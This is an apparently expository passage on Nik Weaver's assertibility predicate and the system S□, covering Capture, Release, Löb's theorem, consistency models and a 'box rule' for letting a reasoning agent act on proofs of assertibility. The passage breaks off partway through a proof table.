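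In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) admits that a compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but argues that we keep accepting new axioms and nothing outside our own reasoning guarantees that they will remain consistent. We may be convinced that no such proof exists, but problems arise when we use this conviction to justify Release and then use Release in further proofs. In 2009 he made a similar point about a policy of rejecting any new principle that leads to a contradiction. The policy is sensible as an informal guide, but if we adopted it in a form that let us infer that our reasoning is consistent, we could derive the liar sentence and then a contradiction.

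These replies make a good case against using Release as an axiom, but they do not fully answer the objection about meaning. If a compelling argument can have a false conclusion, it is odd to call it a perfect justification. The 2025 wording, that an argument compels us to affirm something, fits the laws better because it describes our position as reasoners, and we could be in that position and still be wrong.

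A defender of Release could also say that it needs no justification, just as modus ponens arguably needs none. The circularity argument does not refute this, but the assertible liar shows that anyone who accepts Release must either restrict self-reference, as Tarski and Goodman did with their levels, or deny that we can always assert what we have proved, as Kurokawa and Dean propose. Weaver gives up Release so that he can keep unrestricted self-reference and the principle that we can always assert what we have proved.

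### Is every truth assertible?

The opposite worry about Capture is that it makes assertibility too easy. On a classical reading of "if", A → □A means that every truth has a warrant. Weaver compares this with what Dummett called principle K, that if a statement is true, it must in principle be possible to know it. Many philosophers reject this principle. For example, the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either odd or even, but there may be no evidence left that would settle which.

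Weaver originally defended Capture by reading "if" constructively. On this reading, Capture means that any argument that compels us to accept A also compels us to accept that A has a proof. It does not mention truths that have no proof. In 2025 he added that Capture might be defensible on verificationist grounds like Dummett's, which tie the truth of a statement to the possibility of establishing it. He also thinks Capture follows from a constructivist picture in which the mathematical universe becomes more explicit as we adopt stronger axioms, so that a statement cannot be true until we have adopted axioms that prove it. This picture concerns only mathematics, so it gives us no reason to accept Capture for other statements, such as those about Caesar's hair.

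An argument Frederic Fitch published in 1963 seems to show that principles like K are absurd. Suppose that every truth can be known, and that A is a truth nobody ever knows. Then "A, and nobody ever knows A" is also a truth, so somebody could know it. That person would know A. But only truths can be known, so it would also be true that nobody ever knows A, which is a contradiction. It appears to follow that every truth is known by somebody at some time. Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that intuitionistic logic gives only the weaker conclusion that if A is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows A. An intuitionist cannot infer from this that somebody does.

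Capture does not directly imply that every truth is known, because □A means that a warrant exists, not that anybody has it. Fitch's argument would have to begin with a warrant for "A, and nobody ever knows A", from which the laws for □ give a warrant for each conjunct. A contradiction follows only if we also suppose that somebody could acquire these warrants, and that having a warrant for a statement ensures that it is true. The second assumption is a form of Release, so rejecting Release blocks Fitch's argument as well as the liar. This does not make Capture any more plausible for truths that have left no evidence.

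### Warrants that no finite reasoner could find

Capture has a surprising consequence in arithmetic, where Weaver's 2013 system keeps excluded middle. Let A be any arithmetical sentence. The system proves A ∨ ¬A. By Capture, A implies □A, and ¬A implies □¬A, so the system also proves

□A ∨ □¬A

There is thus a compelling argument either for or against Goldbach's conjecture, and likewise for every other arithmetical sentence. Weaver notes that no mechanical procedure can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If all assertible sentences of arithmetic are true, as one would hope, then by the result above they are exactly the true ones, so no mechanical procedure can list exactly the assertible sentences either. In that case, no computer, however long it runs, and no person who reasons mechanically could find all the warrants that the system implies exist.

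The two 2025 papers do not list the step from □(A ∨ B) to □A ∨ □B among the laws for □. The problem arises even without this step, since the derivation above uses only Capture and excluded middle.

For any arithmetical formula A, Capture also restores the missing half of the law for "there is", that □∃n A(n) implies □A(n) for some n. Suppose □∃n A(n). If some number satisfies A, then Capture gives □A(n) for that number. If no number does, then Capture gives □¬∃n A(n), which together with □∃n A(n) gives □⊥. The system can show that it is assertible that anything follows from a contradiction, so □A(n) then holds for every n. Weaver left this half out because it would require us to trust the proof that such a number exists, but with excluded middle we can derive it without trusting that proof.

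The infinite proofs that the law for "all" requires also explain how every arithmetical truth could have a warrant. We can verify an equation between particular numbers by calculation, a "there is" statement by giving an example, and an "all" statement by verifying every case. For Goldbach's conjecture, the proof would begin 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and go on forever. The whole list proves the conjecture if it is true, and a finite check of a single number refutes it if it is false. Weaver accepts infinite totalities, and in 2010 he wrote that provability need not be finitary in any sense.

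This reply makes □A ∨ □¬A defensible, but it stretches the meaning of "compels us". Nobody could read an infinite proof, so the claim that every proof is recognisable in principle now refers to an idealised reasoner who could. An agent using the system can prove that either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation is assertible without any way to find out which. Allowing only finite proofs would bring assertibility closer to what real reasoners can establish, but the law that combines proofs of all the cases into one proof would lose its justification. It would also be hard to defend both Capture and classical arithmetic, since Weaver doubts that "A has a finite proof" has a definite truth value for every arithmetical sentence A.

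## How does Weaver's system prove that all its own theorems are assertible?

Weaver's 2013 system, S□, proves that its theorems are assertible much as a logician would normally prove a system sound. The axioms are assertible and the rule of inference preserves assertibility, so every line of every proof is assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because no step requires Release.

### The axioms of S□

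The construction starts from a theory S in the language of arithmetic. S can be PA or any extension of PA whose axioms are mechanically recognisable. The language of S□ adds one symbol, □, which applies to numbers. If g is the code of a sentence A, then □(g) means that A is assertible, and we write it as □A. Every sentence of the enlarged language has a code, so □ can apply to sentences that contain □.

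The logic is intuitionistic, and there are three groups of *main axioms*:

- *The axioms of S.* These include "A or not A" for every arithmetical formula A, so reasoning about numbers remains classical.
- *Logic and induction.* S□ has the axioms of intuitionistic logic and the induction axioms for all formulas, including those that contain □.
- *The laws for □.* These are the laws for "or", "and", "there is", "all" and "if", together with Capture, A → □A.

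S□ therefore has excluded middle for "S□ proves 0 = 1", which is a statement about numbers, but not for □⊥.

Weaver writes every axiom as a sentence without free variables and expresses the usual rules for "all" and "there is" as axioms. The only remaining rule is a general form of modus ponens, which infers ∀n B(n) from ∀n A(n) and ∀n(A(n) → B(n)). The rule also applies with several variables or none.

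The law for "if" can be a single axiom covering all sentences because A and B occur in it only inside □, so the axiom is about their codes. In capture, "if A then □A", A also occurs outside □, where it is asserted. Stating capture for every A in one sentence would require a truth predicate, so capture is an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula.

For any particular main axiom B, the system can use Capture to prove □B. But a proof is finite and can use Capture only finitely many times, so this does not give a proof that *all* the main axioms are assertible. Weaver therefore adds one more axiom. Let Ax(g) be an arithmetical formula that holds exactly when g is the code of a main axiom. The *jump axiom* is

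∀g (Ax(g) → □(g))

The system can already prove every individual case of the jump axiom without assuming it. If a number codes a main axiom, Capture gives the conclusion. Otherwise, PA can refute the premise by calculation. The jump axiom only combines these cases into one statement, so it assumes less of what we wanted to prove than it may seem to. It is not one of the main axioms, so it does not state that it is assertible.

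### Why every theorem is assertible

Let Prov(g) be the arithmetical formula for "g is the code of a theorem of S□". Assertible soundness is the statement

∀g (Prov(g) → □(g))

S□ can prove this as follows:

1. *The main axioms are assertible.* This is the jump axiom.
2. *The jump axiom is assertible.* Call it J. Since J is an axiom and J → □J is an instance of Capture, modus ponens gives □J.
3. *The rule preserves assertibility.* Suppose that ∀n A(n) and ∀n(A(n) → B(n)) are assertible. By the law for "all", A(n) and A(n) → B(n) are assertible for each n. By the law for "if", B(n) is then assertible for each n. The law for "all", used in the other direction, makes ∀n B(n) assertible.
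4. *Every line of a proof is assertible.* Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rule. By induction on its position in the proof, each line is assertible, including the last.

Step 4 proves "the first k lines of this proof are assertible" by induction on k. This statement contains □, so S□ needs induction for the whole language. Step 3 deals with arbitrary lines of an arbitrary proof, so it needs the law for "if" in its general form. A separate axiom for each pair of sentences would not be enough.

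The argument uses neither the laws for "or" and "there is" nor excluded middle for statements about □. Weaver (2015), in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, obtained the same result for PA from a shorter list of laws: Capture, the laws for combining warrants under "and", "if" and "all", and an axiom that plays the role of the jump axiom. The self-verification therefore does not depend on the more disputable claim that a warrant for "A or B" is always a warrant for A or for B.

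### Assertible consistency

S□ also proves □Con(S□), the statement that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver uses an argument from Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, published in 1962. Let N(g) be the statement "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S□", so that Con(S□) is ∀g N(g). S□ can reason about any number g as follows:

- If g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation shows this. S□ can carry out the calculation, so it proves N(g).
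- If g does code such a proof, S□ is inconsistent. It then proves every statement, including N(g).

In both cases N(g) is provable, so S□ proves ∀g Prov(N(g)).

PA can prove the corresponding statement about itself, but it cannot get from ∀g Prov(N(g)) to ∀g N(g), because it would then prove its own consistency. S□ cannot take that step either, but assertible soundness lets it derive ∀g □N(g). The law for "all" then gives □∀g N(g), which is □Con(S□). Because that law relies on infinite proofs, the warrant for consistency may be an infinite collection of warrants, one for each number g.

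Excluded middle for arithmetic gives a more general result by a shorter argument. Prov(A) is an arithmetical statement even when A contains □, so S□ proves "Prov(A) or not Prov(A)". If Prov(A) holds, then A is assertible, and so is Prov(A) → A, which follows from A. If Prov(A) does not hold, then by Capture "not Prov(A)" is assertible, and Prov(A) → A follows from that too. S□ therefore proves

□(Prov(A) → A)

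for every sentence A. Every instance of the soundness schema is assertible, and the instance for ⊥ is assertible consistency.

Neither argument is independent evidence that S□ is consistent. Both leave open the possibility that it is inconsistent, in which case the warrant for its consistency comes from the fact that an inconsistent system proves everything.

These results are compatible with Gödel's second theorem because S□ proves □Con(S□) but does not prove Con(S□). It would need Release to derive Con(S□) from □Con(S□).

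Löb's theorem also applies to S□, so S□ proves Prov(□A) → □A only if it proves □A. Assertible soundness gives Prov(A) → □A, so from Prov(□A) we get only □□A. S□ cannot in general prove □□A → □A. If it proved □□⊥ → □⊥, it would also prove Prov(□⊥) → □⊥, and therefore □⊥ by Löb's theorem.

### The model in which everything is assertible

A proof of assertible soundness would be worthless if S□ were inconsistent. To show that S□ is consistent if S is, Weaver takes any model of S (any interpretation of the arithmetical symbols that makes the axioms of S true) and lets □(g) hold for every g. As before, this makes all the laws for □ true, along with the jump axiom. In the induction axioms, □(t) has the same truth value as 0 = 0, so an axiom that contains □ is equivalent to one that does not.

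The same model shows that S□ proves no arithmetical sentence that S does not already prove, a property called *conservativity*. Suppose S does not prove an arithmetical sentence A. Then S has a model in which A is false. Making everything assertible in this model does not change the truth value of A, because A does not contain □. This gives a model of S□ in which A is false, so S□ does not prove A.

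We can also see this directly from proofs. If we replace every statement of the form □(t) in an S□ proof of A with 0 = 0, the axioms about □ become trivial truths that S can prove, the other axioms become axioms of S or of logic, and A stays the same. Adding proofs of the trivial truths then gives a proof of A in S.

For example, if S is PA, then S□ proves that Goodstein's theorem is assertible but does not prove the theorem itself. PA can prove that, for each n, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence starting at n reaches 0. These proofs become more complex as n grows, and PA cannot combine them into a proof of the theorem. In S□, assertible soundness makes each case assertible, and the law for "all" then makes the theorem assertible.

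### Why S□ does not prove that falsehoods are assertible

The model in which everything is assertible cannot be used to show that □⊥ is unprovable. Neither can any other classical model once the language contains a liar sentence, as Weaver pointed out in 2009 for an earlier system. Excluded middle for □L, where L is the assertible liar, implies □⊥, and every classical model satisfies excluded middle, so every classical model of S□ makes □⊥ true.

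Weaver therefore needed an interpretation in which excluded middle can fail. He used it to prove that if S is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A or A with any larger number of boxes. In 2015 he called the case where A is 0 = 1 *complete consistency*.

The interpretation uses a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, which contain the sentences counted as false at each stage. The following rules determine the members of each set Fᵢ:

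- An equation between numbers is in Fᵢ if its two sides have different values.
- □A is in Fᵢ if A is in the previous set, Fᵢ₋₁. No sentence of the form □A is in F₀.
- "A and B" is in Fᵢ if A or B is in Fᵢ. "A or B" is in Fᵢ if both are.
- ∀n A(n) is in Fᵢ if A(n) is in Fᵢ for at least one n. ∃n A(n) is in Fᵢ if A(n) is in Fᵢ for every n.
- A → B is in Fᵢ if there is a stage j ≤ i for which B is in Fⱼ and A is not.

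F₀ contains exactly the sentences that are false when we interpret arithmetic in the ordinary way and count every sentence as assertible. Each later set contains the one before it, and if a sentence is in one set, the claim that it is assertible is in the next. An arithmetical sentence is in every set if it is false and in none if it is true.

The table below shows where several sentences built from ⊥ belong. "Not A" is A → ⊥, so the rule for "if" also covers negation.

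| Sentence | F₀ | F₁ | F₂ and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | in | in | in |
| □⊥ | out | in | in |
| □□⊥ | out | out | in |
| ¬□⊥ (Release for ⊥) | in | in | in |
| □⊥ ∨ ¬□⊥ (excluded middle) | out | in | in |
| □⊥ → □□⊥ (Capture for □⊥) | out | out | out |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ (Release for □⊥) | out | in | in |
| ¬¬□⊥ | out | out | out |

Since ⊥ is in F₀, □⊥ enters at F₁. The sentence ¬□⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is in F₀ because ⊥ is in F₀ and □⊥ is not, and it stays in all later sets. The disjunction □⊥ ∨ ¬□⊥ is not in F₀, because □⊥ is not, but it is in F₁, because both parts are.

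The instance of Capture would enter only at a stage that contains □□⊥ but not □⊥, and no such stage exists because □⊥ enters first. Release for □⊥ also fails, because F₁ contains □⊥ but not yet □□⊥.

### Why no theorem is ever counted as false

We now need to show that no theorem of S□ belongs to any of these sets. Weaver's 2013 paper leaves most of the checking to the reader, but the main cases are short.

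The rule of inference, modus ponens, cannot lead from two sentences outside Fᵢ to one inside it, because if B is in Fᵢ and A is not, then A → B is in Fᵢ. For the general form of the rule, if ∀n B(n) is in Fᵢ, then B(n) is in Fᵢ for some n, and the same argument applies to that n.

*The axioms of S.* Since S is sound, these axioms are true arithmetical sentences, so they are not in any of the sets.

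The most complicated propositional axiom is (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). Weaver worked through it in 2025 for a related system, and a similar argument works here. If this axiom were in one of the sets, some Fⱼ would contain (A → B) → (A → C) but not A → (B → C). By the rule for "if", some Fₖ with k ≤ j would then contain A → C but not A → B, and some Fₘ with m ≤ k would contain C but not A. If B were in Fₘ, then A → B would be in Fₘ and so in Fₖ, which is impossible. So Fₘ contains C but not B, and therefore contains B → C. Since Fₘ does not contain A, it also contains A → (B → C), which must then be in Fⱼ, contradicting the choice of Fⱼ.

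*Induction.* Suppose ∀x φ(x) is in Fⱼ, and let n be the smallest number for which φ(n) is in Fⱼ. If n is 0, then φ(0) is in Fⱼ. Otherwise φ(n − 1) is not in Fⱼ and φ(n) is, so φ(n − 1) → φ(n) is in Fⱼ. In both cases the premise of the induction axiom is in Fⱼ, so no stage contains the conclusion without the premise.

An instance of Capture could enter only at a stage Fⱼ that contains □A but not A. No such stage exists, because if □A is in Fⱼ, then A is in Fⱼ₋₁ and therefore also in Fⱼ. For the law for "if", suppose that □A → □B is in Fⱼ. Then at some stage k ≤ j, □B is in Fₖ and □A is not. So B is in Fₖ₋₁ and A is not, which means A → B is in Fₖ₋₁. Hence □(A → B) is in Fₖ and therefore in Fⱼ. The other laws for □ follow directly from the rules for "and", "or", "all" and "there is".

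*The jump axiom* could be in Fᵢ only if □B were in one of the sets for some main axiom B. Then B itself would be in an earlier set, which the previous cases rule out.

Therefore, no theorem of S□ is in any of the sets. If A is a false arithmetical sentence, then A is in F₀, □A is in F₁, □□A is in F₂, and so on. This means that none of these sentences is a theorem.

In his 2015 slides, Weaver describes this construction as an "upside-down Kripke model". Kripke models are a standard way to interpret intuitionistic logic. They consist of stages at which more and more sentences hold, and A → B holds at a stage if, at that stage and every later one, B holds whenever A does. Weaver's construction becomes such a model if a sentence counts as holding at stage i when it is not in Fᵢ. Since the sets Fᵢ grow as i increases, fewer sentences hold at higher-numbered stages, so the order is reversed and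 lower-numbered stages count as later.

A sentence can be outside all the sets without being a theorem. For example, if S is sound, Con(S□) is a true arithmetical sentence, so it is not in any of the sets, but by Gödel's theorem S□ does not prove it.

In contrast, S□ proves ¬¬□⊥, the last sentence in the table, because ¬□⊥ is the single instance of Release that is enough to bring back the liar contradiction. S□ therefore refutes the statement that no falsehood is assertible, even though it never proves that any particular arithmetical falsehood is assertible. Weaver reads ¬¬□⊥ constructively to mean that we cannot rule out that ⊥ is assertible.

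### Why S must be sound

Complete consistency requires S to be sound, and it is not enough for S to be consistent. Weaver's example is PA together with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). This S is consistent, so S□ is consistent too. But S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible:

1. ¬Con(PA) is the statement that PA proves 0 = 1.
2. S□ contains PA and can verify that it does, so it proves that S□ proves 0 = 1.
3. Assertible soundness then gives □(0 = 1).

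S□ also proves that 0 = 1 implies every sentence A and that this implication is assertible, so it can prove □A for every A. The proof of complete consistency fails at the case for the axioms of S, because ¬Con(PA) is false and therefore belongs to F₀.

S□ proves its own assertible soundness whether or not S is sound, so we need other grounds for trusting the base theory S. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound. For ZFC, Weaver expects a version of complete consistency to hold if there are inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. If S□ is consistent, it also cannot prove its own complete consistency, because complete consistency implies Con(S□).

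### What changes with the Release rule

The Release rule lets us infer A once we have proved □A. We can add it to S□ and still use the sets F₀, F₁, F₂, … to show that no arithmetical falsehood is provable. If A is in one of the sets, □A is in the next. So if □A is not in any of them, neither is A, and the rule cannot let us infer a sentence we have counted as false. Weaver used this argument in 2011 for a propositional system with the rule.

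*The Friedman-Sheard programme in intuitionistic logic* (Leigh and Rathjen, 2012) independently supports this combination of principles. It determines which combinations of fifteen principles for a truth predicate in arithmetic are consistent over an intuitionistic base theory. Capture and the Release rule are consistent together over that base, but they are inconsistent in classical logic, where excluded middle for the liar sentence gives □⊥ and the Release rule then gives ⊥. In this classification, no consistent set that contains Capture also contains the principle that a sentence and its negation are never both true. This agrees with the fact that S□ refutes ¬□⊥.

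With the Release rule, S□ is no longer conservative over S. The model in which everything is assertible violates the rule, because it makes □⊥ true and ⊥ false. The enlarged system can infer Con(S□) from □Con(S□), and therefore proves Con(S), which S cannot prove if S is consistent. If S is PA, the enlarged system also proves Goodstein's theorem, since S□ already proves that the theorem is assertible.

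More generally, the enlarged system proves ∀x(Prov(φ(x)) → φ(x)) for every arithmetical formula φ, where Prov still means provability in S□ without the rule. Logicians call this *uniform reflection*. According to *Feferman Completeness*, Feferman proved that any true arithmetical sentence becomes provable if one starts with PA and repeatedly adds uniform reflection, continuing into the transfinite in a suitable way. No single system with mechanically recognisable axioms can prove every true arithmetical sentence, so S□ with the Release rule can prove only some of them.

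The rule also weakens assertible soundness. Suppose a proof contains the line □A and then uses the rule to infer A. The earlier argument shows that □A is assertible, which gives □□A but not □A, so A now has two boxes in front of it instead of one. We can use Capture to add a box to the other lines and continue the proof, but each further use of the rule may require another box. After k uses, we can conclude only that the last line holds with k + 1 boxes in front of it.

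If the enlarged system is consistent, it cannot prove, for any fixed m, that each of its theorems holds with m boxes in front. Suppose it could. By the argument from excluded middle for Prov(⊥), it would then prove the statement of its own consistency with m boxes in front. Applying the Release rule m times would remove the boxes and give a proof of its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem the system would be inconsistent. A consistent extension of S□ therefore cannot have both the Release rule and a theorem that all its own theorems are assertible.

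## How does assertibility license an agent to act?

If a proof of A permits an agent that reasons in S□ to take an action, the agent's designers can also let it take that action on a proof of □A, the statement that A is assertible. Weaver calls this permission the *box rule*. S□ often proves □A where it cannot prove A, so the rule lets the agent use knowledge that would otherwise have no practical value.

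In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver illustrated the problem with an agent, M, that wants to build a spaceship but may do so only after proving that it will not explode. Let A be the statement that the ship will not explode. We can keep A within arithmetic by supposing that the ship's behaviour can be calculated from its design.

### Four ways to get stuck

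Suppose first that M reasons in an ordinary system S, such as PA. M has an idea for a proof of A and writes a program that reasons in S to fill in the tedious details. The program reports that it has found a proof. M has already proved that the program works correctly, so M knows that S proves A, but because of the Löbian obstacle it still has to check the proof line by line. M cannot rely on a reasoner in its environment even when it knows that the reasoner is correct, which Weaver calls the problem of *naturalistic trust*.

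M can also get stuck when no assistant is involved. It may find a procedure for generating a proof of A, and a short argument that the procedure works, when the proof itself would be too long for M ever to produce. M then knows that it could prove A if it had enough time and memory. In this case, which Weaver calls *reflective trust*, M cannot rely even on its own reasoning before carrying it out.

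For *reflectively coherent trust*, let A(n) be the statement that the ship does not explode in the nth second of its flight, so that A is ∀n A(n). M may be able to prove A(n) for each n without being able to prove ∀n A(n). This alone is not strange, since the ship might survive each second for a different reason. But even if M has also proved ∀n Prov(A(n)), the single theorem that every case has a proof, it cannot conclude that the ship will not explode.

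A contrived example shows that more computing power may not help. A ship carries a bomb, and in second n of the flight a computer detonates the bomb if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. A(n) then amounts to the statement that n does not code such a proof. By Feferman's argument from the previous section, S proves ∀n Prov(A(n)). But ∀n A(n) is equivalent to Con(S), which S cannot prove if it is consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether one could design S to prove ∀n A(n) whenever it proves ∀n Prov(A(n)). Weaver used Feferman's argument to show that no consistent formal system containing PA has this property.

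The last situation, *disjunctive trust*, came to Weaver from Cameron Freer. Suppose M proves that the ship will not explode if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture related to the prime numbers, is true. It also proves that if the hypothesis is false, S contains a proof that the ship will not explode. One can state the hypothesis in arithmetic, where M has excluded middle, so M concludes

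A ∨ Prov(A)

Both alternatives seem to justify building the ship, but M does not know which holds and cannot prove either. The difficulty depends on classical arithmetic, since an agent that proved "A or Prov(A)" in Heyting arithmetic could always find a proof of one of the alternatives.

### Two repairs that fail

The obvious repair is to let M act on Prov(A) as well as on A. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because M still does not infer A from Prov(A). The repair resolves the cases of the assistant and the very long proof, where M has Prov(A) and lacks only permission to act on it.

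The new licence does not help with ∀n Prov(A(n)), because it is Prov(∀n A(n)), which says that one proof covers every second of the flight. For the ship with the bomb, this licence states that S proves Con(S). But S can prove Gödel's second theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. If S proved the licence, it could therefore prove that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and hence that the bomb will go off.

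The repair also fails for A ∨ Prov(A), because M has proved neither alternative. Adding Prov(Prov(A)) and so on to the list of licences doesn't help. If S proved A → Prov(A), M could derive Prov(A) from either alternative, but S does not prove that implication in general. The designers could add "A or Prov(A)" to the list, but M might then prove that, for each second n, A(n) holds or is provable, and that statement would not be on the list.

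A bolder repair is to ignore provability. If A is a licence, the designers could also accept any statement that becomes A when one deletes every "is provable". Then ∀n Prov(A(n)) becomes ∀n A(n), and A ∨ Prov(A) becomes "A or A", so M may build the ship in all four situations.

Unfortunately, deletion can turn a theorem into a falsehood. PA proves the following form of Gödel's second theorem, where Prov means provability in PA:

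Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0 = 1)

This says that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. After the deletion it becomes

Con(PA) → 0 = 1

which says that PA is inconsistent. The original conditional is true because PA does not prove its own consistency, so its premise is false. Deletion replaces this premise with Con(PA), which is true, and leaves a false conclusion.

This example also applies to a ship whose engine overheats and explodes unless the ship's computer eventually finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The ship is safe only if PA is inconsistent, so M must prove Con(PA) → 0 = 1 before building it. Under the deletion rule, a theorem of PA would license M to build the ship, which would certainly explode.

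### The box rule in each situation

Weaver now has M reason in S□, or in another system that has an assertibility predicate and proves its own assertible soundness, and has the designers add the box rule to M's instructions. From here on, Prov means provability in S□. It also covers the proofs of an assistant that reasons in S, because every proof in S is also a proof in S□, and S□ can verify this.

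For the assistant's report, M reasons as follows:

1. The program has reported a proof of A. *(M observes this and accepts it as a premise.)*
2. If the program reports a proof of A, then Prov(A). *(M has proved that the program works correctly.)*
3. Prov(A). *(Modus ponens, from 1 and 2.)*
4. Prov(A) → □A. *(Assertible soundness.)*
5. □A. *(Modus ponens, from 3 and 4.)*

By the box rule, M may now build the ship, even though it has not looked at any of the assistant's proof. This depends on M having read the report correctly, which no theorem guarantees.

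The proof that is too long to write out needs no observation:

1. The procedure eventually stops and produces a proof of A. *(M has proved this.)*
2. Prov(A). *(From 1, since Prov(A) means that such a proof exists.)*
3. Prov(A) → □A. *(Assertible soundness.)*
4. □A. *(Modus ponens, from 2 and 3.)*

When M knows only that each second of the flight has its own proof, it also needs the law for "all":

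1. ∀n Prov(A(n)). *(M has proved this.)*
2. ∀n □A(n). *(Assertible soundness, applied to each A(n).)*
3. □∀n A(n). *(The law for "all".)*

This works even for the ship with the bomb, where M cannot prove ∀n A(n). M's permission to build this ship depends on an idealisation, because the law for "all" relies on infinite warrants.

The Riemann hypothesis case uses Capture:

1. A ∨ Prov(A). *(M has proved this.)*
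2. A → □A. *(Capture.)*
3. Prov(A) → □A. *(Assertible soundness.)*
4. □A. *(From 1, 2 and 3, since both alternatives lead to it.)*

Using □A instead of Prov(A) fixes the problem in the first repair. A and Prov(A) each imply □A, so M does not need to know which alternative holds. The derivation also avoids the debatable law that a warrant for "A or B" is always a warrant for A or for B.

The same steps handle mixed cases. If M proves that, for each n, A(n) holds or is provable, it can derive □A(n) for each n and then □∀n A(n). Because M can combine these cases within its logic, the designers do not need to anticipate what form its knowledge will take.

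The box rule also applies to its own results, so □□A is a licence just as □A is, and so on for any number of boxes. This matters if an assistant that reasons in S□ reports only that it has proved □A, because M can derive □□A from the report, but S□ has no general way to remove the extra box.

### Does the rule license too much?

Since the deletion rule would have let M build a ship that was bound to explode, one might worry that the box rule does the same. Weaver tests it on the theorem that caused the trouble, Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0 = 1). To build the ship with the overheating engine, M would need to derive

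□(Con(PA) → 0 = 1)

Assertible soundness lets M replace the conclusion of the theorem with □(0 = 1), because whatever is provable is assertible. M cannot replace the premise with □Con(PA), because that would require the converse, that whatever is assertible is provable. Even if M had □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), it could not infer □(Con(PA) → 0 = 1), because the law for "if" allows inference from □(A → B) to □A → □B but not the reverse.

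This shows only that the obvious derivation fails. But by the theorem in the previous section, if S is sound, S□ never proves a false arithmetical sentence, with or without boxes in front of it. Con(PA) → 0 = 1 is false, so no other derivation will give M this licence either.

The rule does license too much if S is unsound, even if S is consistent. As Weaver's example in the previous section showed, S□ proves □A for every A when S is PA + ¬Con(PA). Under the original instructions, M could build only the ships that it could prove safe, though some of these proofs might rely on the false axiom ¬Con(PA). Under the box rule, it could build any ship.

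### The trust is in the rule for acting

M has still not proved that the ship will not explode. As Weaver stressed to Muehlhauser, Löb's theorem still applies, and the agent cannot infer A from knowing that a proof of A exists. Because S□ is conservative over S, M will never prove that the ship with the bomb is safe, although M has permission to build the ship.

Only the agent's instructions have changed. The box rule connects theorems with actions and is not a rule of inference, so no theorem of S□ depends on it. Therefore, unlike the Release rule, it does not weaken assertible soundness.

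M can still use □A in its later plans. Suppose M may sell tickets only after proving C, the statement that the passengers will survive, and suppose it can prove A → C. By Capture, this implication is assertible. The law for "if" then gives □A → □C, so M can derive □C from □A and sell the tickets. M can reason through a long plan this way, with a box in front of each conclusion, as long as the box rule applies to every action in the plan.

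M cannot justify the box rule. To prove that the rule lets it build only safe ships, M would have to infer A from □A, the step Release would provide. The designers must decide that a proof of □A is enough to act on, and their reasons must include confidence in S.

### Is confidence in one's own logic a theorem?

Morgan Rogers's *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* draws a more radical conclusion from the gap between proving and trusting, which is that nothing within a formal logic L can guarantee that L and its interpretation fit the world. To use L, an agent needs an interpretation that connects L's symbols with things in the agent's environment, and L's rules may lead to false conclusions under that interpretation. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will make mistakes about the game even if it follows its logic correctly.

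According to Rogers, an agent that acts on its own proofs must therefore already believe that its logic, L, is sound. This belief need not be a theorem of L. It also applies to proofs from other sources, so an agent that receives a proof in L from an assistant should expect the conclusion to hold, just as if it had found the proof itself. Rogers concludes that the Löbian obstacle disappears. The agent should hold its belief in soundness without complete certainty, test it against experience, and change its logic or its interpretation if they fail.

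Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, asked Rogers in the comments what an agent with this belief would do differently. If the belief becomes an axiom, the agent reasons in a stronger system L′ and meets the same obstacle. It can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its belief about L, including itself. Rogers had written that adding such beliefs as axioms would make the system inconsistent, but Demski pointed out that this holds only for the belief "L together with this very belief is sound".

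If the belief does not become an axiom, its effect on the agent is unclear. Demski argued that an agent could have an interpretation of its logic and every proof in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper would still apply to it. Rogers replied that the agent's reasoning does not change, and that we should stop requiring it to prove that its interpretation is sound. An assistant does not need to believe anything about L, since only its proofs in L matter. Rogers later suggested that both agents could reason in L′ but accept only proofs in L from each other. Demski answered that this restates the obstacle, because the agents still could not endorse the full system they reason in.

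Rogers is right that no agent can get all of its confidence in its logic from theorems of that logic. If M acts on a proof of A, its designers have already decided that proofs in S are a good enough basis for action, and nothing M proves could replace this decision. It is also odd for M to build the ship after checking a proof but not after learning from a reliable program that the proof exists. But Demski's question still needs an answer, because a belief that affects neither M's proofs nor its actions will not lead M to build the ship.

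Weaver's proposal changes both the logic and the conditions for action. Demski noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own solutions also change both, and considered this an important insight. An agent that used "S is sound" as an axiom could resolve all four situations and obtain A itself, but only when the proofs are in S. With the box rule, M can act on proofs anywhere in S□, including those that use assertible soundness, but it obtains only □A. This works for an assistant that proves theorems while M does the acting, but Demski wanted an agent that could also delegate the power to act.

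## What has the agent learned when it proves that a statement is assertible?

When M proves □A for an arithmetical statement A, it has proved only that either A holds or 0 = 1 is assertible. If A is the statement that the ship will not explode, M knows that the ship is safe unless there is a compelling argument for a falsehood. Most people would dismiss that possibility, but M cannot, because S□ refutes the statement that 0 = 1 is not assertible. These results follow from the axioms of S□ in a few steps, beginning with Löb's theorem for □.

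### Löb's theorem for □

The general proof of Löb's theorem works for any predicate that meets the three derivability conditions, and □ meets them. So S□ proves Release for A (□A → A) only if it proves A.

S□ also proves a stronger result, in which the theorem is a single implication:

(□A → A) → A

To derive it, let ψ be a sentence that S□ proves equivalent to □ψ → A. The usual construction of self-referential sentences supplies one.

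| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) | Choice of ψ |
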